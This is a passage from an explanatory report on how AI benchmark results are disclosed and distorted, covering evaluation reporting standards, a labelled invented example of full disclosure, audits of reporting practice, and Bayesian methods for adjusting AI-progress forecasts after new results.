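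The standards cover human baselines in more detail than comparisons with rival models. McCaslin and colleagues ask how testers recruited the human participants, how well the participants did, and how their test differed from the AI's. If there was no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another comparison. Reuel and colleagues record whether a score came from the model's developer or from someone else, which would reveal when a launch table combines scores from several sources. But none of the standards clearly requires a developer to tune a rival's model as carefully as its own. The Network accepts different prompts for different models when the aim is to find out the most each can do. It also asks evaluators to record every setting they tried and discarded, and publishing those records for all the models would show which ones they tuned most.

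The sources agree much more on reporting uncertainty. STREAM's checklist includes a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs, and the Network calls for standard errors or intervals with every result. In its letter, Princeton University credits the NIST draft with separating chance variation between runs from chance variation in which questions the test contains, a distinction NIST covers at length in AI 800-3. But the sample cards in EvalCards give scores without error estimates, and Evaluation Cards flags disagreements between testers without accounting for chance.

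### No rules for drawing the chart

None of these standards appears to cover how a developer draws a chart. STREAM's checklist and the Network's advice don't mention axes, and the Princeton letter, which goes through the NIST draft practice by practice, doesn't mention any rule about them. A company could therefore follow all the advice and still publish a bar chart whose axis starts at 70.

This table matches each distortion with the disclosure that would expose it.

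| Distortion | What to disclose | Where a standard covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Misdrawn bars or a truncated axis | The score on every bar and a labelled axis | None found |
| A log cost axis without numbers | Labels on the axis and the data behind the chart | None found |
| Hidden compute | Tokens and cost per task, including failed attempts | Moghadasi and Ghaderi's manifest; in part, Evaluation Cards (limits on agents) |
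| Extra attempts | How many attempts, and how they became one score | The Network; the manifest |
| A weak or borrowed baseline | Who tested each rival, and with what settings | In part, STREAM (mostly human baselines) and Evaluation Cards (who reported the score) |
| Missing tasks | How many tasks the tester ran, out of how many, and why | The manifest; in part, STREAM |
| Selected benchmarks | Every benchmark the developer ran, including those it lost | In part, Evaluation Cards (a link to a plan registered in advance) |
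| A favourable harness | Its name, version, tools and limits | Evaluation Cards; the manifest |
| A special version of the model | The exact version, and whether customers can use it | STREAM and the Network (version only) |
| Missing error bars | The standard error and which kinds of chance it covers | STREAM; the Network; the NIST draft |

The missing chart rules would require printed numbers, labels on both axes, bars that start at zero or dots instead of bars, and a data file that others can download. The data file matters most, because it lets anyone redraw the chart.

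### A complete disclosure

Here is what a full report of one result could look like. The company, its models and the benchmark are all invented.

Tern Labs claims that its new coding model, Heron 2, solves 70% of the tasks in FixBench with one attempt at each. That is 8 percentage points more than Heron 1, at a 50% higher cost. The company does not claim a lead over its rival Osprey, because the difference is within the margin of error.

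| | Heron 2 | Heron 1 | Osprey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved on one attempt (pass@1) | 70.0% | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Solved on all five attempts (pass^5) | 49.0% | 40.8% | 50.0% |
| Cost per attempt | $1.20 | $0.80 | $1.50 |
| Heron 2's lead on one attempt | – | 8.0 points | 1.0 point |
| 95% interval for that lead | – | 3.1 to 12.9 | −4.5 to 6.5 |

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Tester | Tern Labs tested all three models in November 2026. No outside group has repeated the test. |
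| Models | The versions on sale on November 9, with normal safeguards, each at its highest effort setting. |
| Tasks | 196 of the 200 tasks in FixBench 2.1. The other four would not start on Tern Labs' machines. If Heron 2 had failed or solved all four every time, its score would be 68.6% or 70.6%. |
| Harness | The benchmark's own, version 3.2, for all three models. It provides a command line and a file editor but no internet, and it stops after 100 steps or 90 minutes. |
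| Attempts | Five per task, with no selection. Timeouts, refusals and blank answers count as failures. Tern Labs repeated three attempts that a network outage had interrupted. |
| Tuning | Tern Labs tried three prompts for each model on 40 practice tasks from outside the benchmark, and kept each model's best. |
| Tokens | Per attempt, Heron 2 read 1 million cached tokens and 200,000 new ones, and wrote 30,000. List prices per million are $0.20, $2 and $20. |
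| Uncertainty | Heron 2's score has a standard error of 2.6 points. The intervals compare the models task by task, and cover both the choice of tasks and the variation between runs. |
| Other tests | Tern Labs ran 11 coding benchmarks and publishes all 11. Heron 2 trails Osprey on four. |
| Chart | The score axis runs from 0 to 100%. The cost axis is logarithmic, with labels at $0.10, $1 and $10. |
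| Files | The prompts, the transcripts and the result of every attempt are available to download. |

A reader can check much of this without contacting the company. The three kinds of tokens cost $0.20, $0.40 and $0.60, which add up to $1.20. Heron 2 costs $0.40 more per task than Heron 1 and solves eight more tasks per hundred, so each additional solved task costs $5. Osprey costs 25% more than Heron 2 and scores about the same, but it does slightly better when every attempt has to succeed.

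None of this proves that FixBench is a good test. Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that a paper could get full marks for disclosure and still use the wrong benchmark, or a model that was trained on the answers.

### How much testers disclose now

Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored twelve well-known benchmark papers on how fully they disclosed five kinds of information, giving each kind 0 if it was absent, 0.5 if partial and 1 if fully disclosed. Eight papers introduced agent benchmarks, such as SWE-bench and OSWorld, and four introduced older question-and-answer or programming tests, such as MMLU.

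| Information | Eight agent papers | Four older kinds of test |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Types of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers stated the inference cost. AgentBench came closest by giving the number of calls to the model, but it didn't give the token counts or prices needed to calculate the cost. None of the papers identified its software environment by a fixed fingerprint. Several gave only a name, which can refer to different software a year later.

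Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness row pulls down the average for agents, but by their own numbers, the average would fall slightly, to 0.36, without that row. The gap comes from the other rows, above all cost.

This audit is small. One person scored each paper in a single pass, and several scores were close calls. For two of the papers, the auditor had only the abstract and the public code repository. The papers introduced benchmarks, some of them years ago, so they are weak evidence of what developers disclose today. The audit found no false statements, which may be its most useful finding. Every zero was for an omission, which suggests that researchers would often supply the missing detail if a form or program prompted them for it.

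Reuel and colleagues audited about 102,000 results. They checked for the temperature and the maximum answer length and, for agents, also the harness, the test plan and the limits on the run. At least one of these details was missing from 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Agent results never included the test plan or the limits. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the desired documentation, or about three of the 28 fields, and no benchmark linked to a plan registered in advance.

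For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the collection had reports from both the developer and an outsider. The outsiders' reports gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' reports gave none. Readers usually don't have two reports to compare.

These figures probably make disclosure look worse than it is. Much of the collection comes from leaderboards and testing software that records its settings automatically. If a developer states the temperature in a paragraph of a system card, the setting may never reach the database. Some reasoning models also don't let users choose a temperature. So although the audit is strong evidence that a program can't find the settings, it is weaker evidence that nobody published them.

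Dhar and colleagues had a similar experience when they filled in sample cards by hand. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, they left the metric blank for six of the 11 benchmarks and left the whole safety section empty.

### Why developers leave things out

The simplest reason is that the standards are voluntary. In another draft standard, NIST explains that even the word "shall" in such a document carries no regulatory intent and defines only what a company must do before it can claim to conform. A voluntary standard still has some force, because outsiders can check a claim of conformity and expose a false one. But a company that makes no such claim has broken no rule.

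A developer that discloses more than its rivals can also look worse. Suppose two companies each report a score of 75%, and only one adds that its model cost $20 per task and that the margin of error is 8 points. Many readers will prefer the other model, although it may cost more and its score may be no more certain. Reuel and colleagues call inconsistent reporting a coordination problem. They doubt that another standard will solve it, so they built a system that combines existing ones.

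Secrecy is sometimes justified. A company may have spent months on a harness that it doesn't want to give away, and publishing a benchmark's questions lets future models train on them. Details of a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon. For such cases, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer show the sensitive details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in its report. Owners of private benchmarks can similarly publish the result for each task under a code number without revealing the task. These reasons don't justify hiding the number of attempts or the cost per task, because neither would help anyone copy the model, and a customer can measure the cost by paying to use the model.

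Developers usually want high scores, but they may want low ones on the tests of dangerous abilities that STREAM covers. A developer can get a low score by testing only with safeguards switched on, or by making little effort to bring out the model's best performance. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask that reports state which safeguards were active and how the testers tried to get high scores.

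The work of documenting results is an obstacle, especially shortly before a launch, when several teams may be rushing to finish tests. Reuel and colleagues note that people filling in checklists have to enter the same information repeatedly, and that such documentation has not been widely adopted in the past. Moghadasi and Ghaderi are more hopeful, noting that machine learning researchers did eventually adopt model cards and reproducibility checklists. Both views can be right, because a researcher may attach a model card but leave most of it empty.

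Testers can avoid most of the typing by having software save the details of every run to a file, called a manifest. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote additions of about 30 lines each that do this for two open-source agent harnesses. But running an agent on all 2,294 tasks of the original SWE-bench still costs thousands of dollars per model, which is why testers use subsets. The Network says it doesn't know which of its practices a tester with little money should put first. Reporting the number of tasks, the number of attempts and the total cost would be a good start, because the tester already has all three numbers.

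### Which remedies have worked

There is no direct evidence that any of these standards has improved developers' reports. The papers proposing the standards were published at the same time as the standards themselves, so they could not measure their later effects. Reuel and colleagues' interviewees included five policy staff, one of whom was impressed by how much time Evaluation Cards saved. This shows that the system can help readers, but not that developers will fill it in.

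Benchmark owners have the best record, because they control something that developers want. ARC Prize shows a cost per task for each model on its leaderboard, and Datacurve runs every model on its public leaderboard in the same harness. Both leaderboards give readers information that all eight agent papers in the audit left out. LMArena promised stricter labels for developers who test many private variants, after outside researchers exposed the practice. But a developer can still run the benchmark itself and publish the score elsewhere, as Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all did with DeepSWE in September 2026.

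A benchmark owner could extend its rules to such scores. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that leaderboards accept a manifest with each submission, show which fields are missing, and group results that share the same tasks and harness. The owner wouldn't need to run a model or get developers to agree with one another. As far as their paper shows, no leaderboard has tested the idea, but it would show missing fields next to the score, where a customer might ask about them.

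Independent reruns can correct the record, as they did for o3 and Llama 4 Maverick, but the correction usually comes after the headlines. Reruns also cost money, and outsiders can't rerun a model that the developer hasn't released. NIST began its own testing programme in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the programme will grade models on exclusive data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* adds that developers don't see the test data in advance and that the programme starts with models that handle both images and text. This protects against both leaked questions and unequal testing, but readers can't see the questions either, so they have to trust NIST about them.

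Published logs have already proved useful. The task-by-task DeepSWE results allow paired comparisons, and complete transcripts provide more detail. When the Princeton researchers searched customer service agents' transcripts for broken rules, they found that the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which the agents' overall scores would not have shown. The gap between 16.6% and zero in the audit by Reuel and colleagues also fits the idea that automatic logging helps, although outside testers have other reasons to be open, such as having no product to sell.

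Large buyers could put more pressure on developers than any voluntary standard, because they can refuse to consider a model unless its reported results include a cost per task and a margin of error. NIST's AI centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government, to support the evaluation of AI systems that agencies might buy. As announced, the agreement does not require developers to report those figures.

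Governments don't always follow this advice. On August 3, 2026, the White House said it had finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not release the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the framework would expose any of the distortions in the table above.

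## Adjust a forecast after a new result

Once a reader has corrected a score, the next question is how far it should change a forecast. Bayes' rule answers this by comparing how well two views predicted the result:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result under fast progress ÷ chance under slow progress).

Statisticians call the part in brackets the likelihood ratio. If a result is five times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress, even odds become 5 to 1, or an 83% probability of fast progress. If the result is equally likely under both, the ratio is 1 and the result is no evidence either way, however impressive it looks.

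### A worked update

Before calculating the ratio, the forecaster restates the headline result as a single-attempt score at a known cost, compares it with a matched baseline, and adds an uncertainty interval. All the numbers in this example are invented.

A company announces that its new coding model scores 82%, against 60% for its predecessor. The 82% is the best of eight attempts, and a single attempt scores 74%. The predecessor scored 60% in an older harness and scores 64% in the new one. The new model also costs more per task, and it scores 71% when limited to its predecessor's cost. These corrections reduce the gain from 22 points to 7.

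Before the launch, a forecaster had written down that fast progress means a gain of about 12 points per model generation, and slow progress about 4, for single attempts at equal cost. The measured gain has a standard error of 3 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 13. Gains also vary between benchmarks, say with a standard deviation of 4 points, even when the underlying rate of progress is the same. Together the two make √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. If the results follow a bell curve, the likelihood ratio is

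e^((s² − f²) ÷ (2 × 5²))

where s is the distance between the result and the slow prediction, and f is its distance from the fast one. For a gain of 7 points, s is 3 and f is 5, so the ratio is 0.73.

| Gain the forecaster uses | Points | Likelihood ratio | Chance of fast progress, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 22 | 88 | 99% |
| Single attempt | 14 | 6.8 | 87% |
| Both models in the same harness | 10 | 1.9 | 65% |
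| Both models at the same cost | 7 | 0.73 | 42% |

From the headline gain, the forecaster would have become almost certain of fast progress, but the corrected gain is weak evidence of slow progress. The ratio of 88 should have looked suspicious even without the correction, because a 22-point gain is far above both predictions. A gain that large suggests that the measurement is off or that neither view was right.

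Comparing results at equal cost makes sense when the question is how quickly models are getting better. Someone forecasting what AI will be able to do at any price should not adjust the new result for extra spending, but then the predictions for fast and slow progress must also include the expected growth in spending.

### When the developer picks the test

Choosing which results to report changes the likelihoods even if every published number is correct. Suppose a jump on any one test has a 50% chance under fast progress and a 10% chance under slow progress. If everyone knew in advance which test the developer would report, a jump would have a likelihood ratio of 50 ÷ 10 = 5 and would raise the probability of fast progress from 50% to 83%.

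Now suppose the developer runs ten independent tests and shows only the best. The reader will see a jump unless all ten lack one. The chance of seeing a jump is 1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 99.9% under fast progress and 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65.1% under slow progress. The ratio of these chances falls to 1.53, so a reader who started at 50% on fast progress moves only to 61%.

| Tests run, best one shown | Chance of seeing a jump, fast | Chance of seeing a jump, slow | Chance of fast progress, from even odds |
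|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| 2 | 75% | 19% | 80% |
| 5 | 97% | 41% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 61% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 88% | 53% |

Real benchmarks aren't independent, because a model that improves at one kind of coding usually improves at others. If all ten tests moved together, they would amount to a single test and the answer would be 83% again. For ten related tests, the answer is between 61% and 83%. Readers often don't know how many tests there were. If one and ten seem equally likely, averaging the chances in those two rows gives 67%.

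All ten results would be much more informative than the best one alone, because the same published jump could come from a set that strongly supports fast progress or one that nearly rules it out. If four of ten independent tests show a jump, the chance of fast progress is 95%. If two do, it is 18%, and if only one does, it is under 3%.

### Constant and growing exaggeration

A forecaster who suspects that scores are inflated needs to know whether the inflation is changing. In this invented series, true ability rises by 10 points a year.

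| Year | True score | Reported, always 10 points too high | Reported, with the excess growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 65% |
| 3 | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Gain per year | 10 points | 10 points | 15 points |

A constant exaggeration makes every model look better than it is but doesn't change the slope of the trend, so forecast dates are too early by a fixed amount, here one year. A growing exaggeration makes the trend too steep, so the error is larger for forecasts further ahead.

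When a quantity grows exponentially, exaggerating it does not change the growth rate as long as every value is multiplied by the same factor. If every time horizon on METR's chart were twice its true value, the doubling time would still be right, and each milestone would arrive one doubling time later than the chart suggests. But if reported horizons grew 16-fold in two years while the exaggeration went from nothing to fourfold, true horizons would have grown only fourfold, and the doubling time would be 12 months instead of six.

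The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, relies on this distinction in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It uses surveys in which Anthropic employees estimated how much AI speeds up their coding. Their estimates rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, so the extra speed (the part above 1) grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3. The forecasters think employees probably overestimate the speed-up, but argue that this would distort the trend only if the bias were growing. Even moderate growth in the bias would not change the trend much. If the first survey was accurate and the second overstated the extra speed by a factor of two, the extra speed still grew sixfold, and its doubling time rises from about 2 months to 2.7. The size of the speed-up is far less certain than its trend, since a METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR itself thought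 were too low.

The best measurement of how much a benchmark exaggerates comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of software projects used in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and decided whether they would accept each one. They also reviewed human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which changes came from AI. They approved only 68% of the human-written fixes, so METR scaled the AI results to count 68% as 100%.

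After scaling, the models scored 24.2 points higher on the automated tests than with the maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7, which is strong evidence that the level measured by the tests is too high. The evidence that the trend is too steep is weaker. Scores from the automated tests rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' approvals, but the standard error was 5.5, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20. When METR kept only the models that had set records, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. A forecaster could reasonably subtract 24 points from the level and make only a small correction to the trend.

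Leaked test questions are a more likely cause of exaggeration that grows over time. OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce some of SWE-bench Verified's original fixes or details of its problem descriptions. It concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected models' exposure to it during training.

### Treat high cost as a delay

A result that costs too much for everyday use still shows that something is possible. One way to put it into a forecast is to estimate how long the price will take to fall:

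delay in years = log(cost now ÷ affordable cost) ÷ log(yearly fall in price).

Suppose a system solves a task for $500 and most buyers would pay only $5. The cost must fall a hundredfold to reach that price, and the forecast for when it will do so depends almost entirely on how fast the cost falls.

| Yearly fall in price | Basis | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | Ord's assumption for o3 | 3.3 years |
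| 22-fold | a 99% fall in 18 months | 1.5 years |
| 390-fold | the first year after o3's ARC-AGI-1 result | 9 months |

The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* quotes the middle rate from an OpenAI employee but questions its accuracy. The last rate depends on ARC Prize's guess about o3's price. A forecast should therefore give the whole range for the delay, from nine months to over three years. The delay applies only to uses that need a low price.

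The gain from extra attempts can be expressed as a delay in the same way. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) excluded the score because it was the best of five attempts, and put the single-attempt record that month at 62%. By about April 2025, that record was 70%. The announced score overstated what one attempt could do in December, but it was only about four months early.

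### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

Between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, AI Digest surveyed 421 people on where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The group was not typical, because half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. A sceptic might have predicted that their forecasts would be far too optimistic.

Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened. The last column of the table gives a sceptical alternative that assumes half the improvement the median forecaster expected.

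| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Half the expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 71.5% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 48.5% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 42.3% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 21% |

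(On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the code that the model starts with and 1 is that of a strong human solution.)

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, SWE-bench Verified. Halving the expected gain would have made all five forecasts worse. Cutting it by one fifth would have fixed the SWE-bench Verified forecast but worsened the other four. If the SWE-bench Verified forecast had started from o3's 71.7%, halving the gain would have given about 80%, which looks accurate, but 71.7% was o3's best-of-five score.

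The Cybench forecasts were off partly because the survey listed the best score as 35%, when a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Some respondents also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

Before OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, the median forecast for the benchmark was roughly 30 points too low. Afterwards it was about 10 points too high. People overreacted, but their forecasts ended up much closer to the truth than if they had ignored the announced score, even though it was a poor guide to the o3 that customers later got.

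Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The ranges contained it 87% of the time for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. Overall, respondents judged their uncertainty about benchmarks roughly correctly.

The outcomes also have measurement problems. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven tasks, and OSWorld's owners changed most of its tasks in July 2025. For FrontierMath, the starting point after o3 was OpenAI's own figure, but the outcome came from Epoch AI's tests, which often give somewhat lower scores.

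### Forecasts for 2026, and older ones

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Both forecasts were more optimistic than most.

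One mistake Todd identifies is treating percentage points as equal steps, when going from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Converting scores to log-odds accounts for this. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to 40.7% in about a year, an increase of 3.5 in log-odds. Another nine months at the same rate would have taken them to about 90%, close to the actual 94%. This calculation has the benefit of hindsight, and part of the rise may come from corrections to faulty problems, but a forecaster could have done it with the information available at the end of 2025.

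AI's results on open problems in mathematics were a bigger surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median answer was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of those problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

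Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in an earlier tournament, held in 2022, which brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI went on to achieve on four tests, and experts in the field gave 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply cautious about all technology. They expected 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured from the air by 2024, and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

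Expert surveys on when AI will match people have also moved consistently towards earlier dates, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes. The surveys asked different people, which explains some of the movement. But a forecaster who can predict which way the next revision will go should already include that change in the current forecast.

### Why a blanket discount fails

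Misleading charts don't justify taking a fixed percentage off every forecast of AI progress. A launch chart can exaggerate one model's lead over its rivals while the whole field improves faster than anyone expected. For example, xAI's chart overstated Grok 3's lead in February 2025, but this had no bearing on whether FrontierMath scores would reach 40% by December. Correcting a particular score for a known fault makes it more accurate. If the forecaster has already corrected the scores, a general discount on the forecast corrects for the same faults twice.

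Some forecasters would have been more accurate if they had predicted slower progress. Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, was too optimistic on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. The AI Futures Project estimates that progress has run at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. At 75%, an event that the scenario places 12 months after its start would happen 16 months after it. These corrections apply to the particular forecasters whose records they are based on.

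The record also doesn't justify raising every forecast. Most of the misses reflect one event, the faster progress that began around 2024, so they are not independent. Todd had expected something halfway between the old trend and the new one. If progress slows, the same forecasters could be too optimistic on a dozen benchmarks at once. People also tend to write forecasting questions about tests where they expect rapid change.

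Individual participants in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. This suggests a more modest rule, which is to continue the corrected trend by default, on a scale that allows for the ceiling, and to depart from it only for a stated reason.

### Benchmarks and real-world effects

The people who forecast benchmarks well in AI Digest's survey did worse on two questions about the wider world.

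| | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half and predicted three times the actual level of public concern. Only 58% of their 80% ranges for revenue contained the actual figure. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI puts the correct figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, but tripling that would still have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion. Cotra's benchmark forecasts were also mostly too high, while her revenue forecast, $17 billion, was too low.

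Benchmark results can overstate AI's real-world effects because benchmark tasks have clear goals and automatic grading. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra checked ten predictions in August and judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than expected. Maths was well ahead, with multiple systems getting perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad and solving even the hardest problem. But it was unclear whether an AI agent could organize a child's birthday party on its own, and organizing a wedding for 100 guests was still far off. Cotra warned that the milestones were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

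Bayes' rule shows why a benchmark can't settle some disagreements. Two people may both expect a model to score 90% on a coding test next year, while one thinks the model will replace programmers and the other thinks it will only help them. The score is equally likely on both views, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Epoch AI observes that some prominent forecasters with short and long timelines disagree in this way. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later forecast benchmark results with similar accuracy.

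To test such views, forecasters need measurements on which their predictions differ, such as revenue, employment or the share of AI-written code that maintainers accept. Even these measurements can conflict. AI companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, but Todd found no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026, as most forecasters had expected.

### When published scores are too low

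Publication delays can make progress look slower than it is. Developers have results before they publish them, so a forecast based on public models starts from an old level. People who answered AI Digest's survey in early December 2024 were working from a FrontierMath record of 2%, a few weeks before OpenAI announced o3's result. If unreleased models are always four months ahead, public scores are too low but show the right rate of progress. If the lead is growing, they also understate that rate.

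Weak elicitation, meaning that testers didn't get the model's best performance, has a similar effect. Small compute budgets are one cause. Another is allowing only one submission. In the METR study of code changes, each agent submitted its work once and could not respond to the reviewer's comments, whereas a human programmer would. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the rejected changes. Some of the 24-point gap therefore comes from the test conditions and could close without a better model.

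A saturated test no longer shows progress. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 did not consistently solve, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks and 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be 84%. The record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which could look like a slowdown in coding ability. The faults may also explain why the survey's 88% forecast was too high, although Epoch AI cites analyses that put the error rate at 5–10%. Leaks, however, raised scores, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

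Forecasters should treat a score at a test's ceiling as a minimum. In the worked example, a gain of 7 points lowered the chance of fast progress to 42%. Suppose instead that the new model rose from 77% to 84% on a test where 84% is the maximum. The true gain could be 7 points or more, so the forecaster should compare the chances of a gain of at least 7. With the same predictions and the same 5-point spread, those chances are 84% under fast progress and 27% under slow progress. The ratio is 3.1, which raises the chance of fast progress from 50% to 75%.
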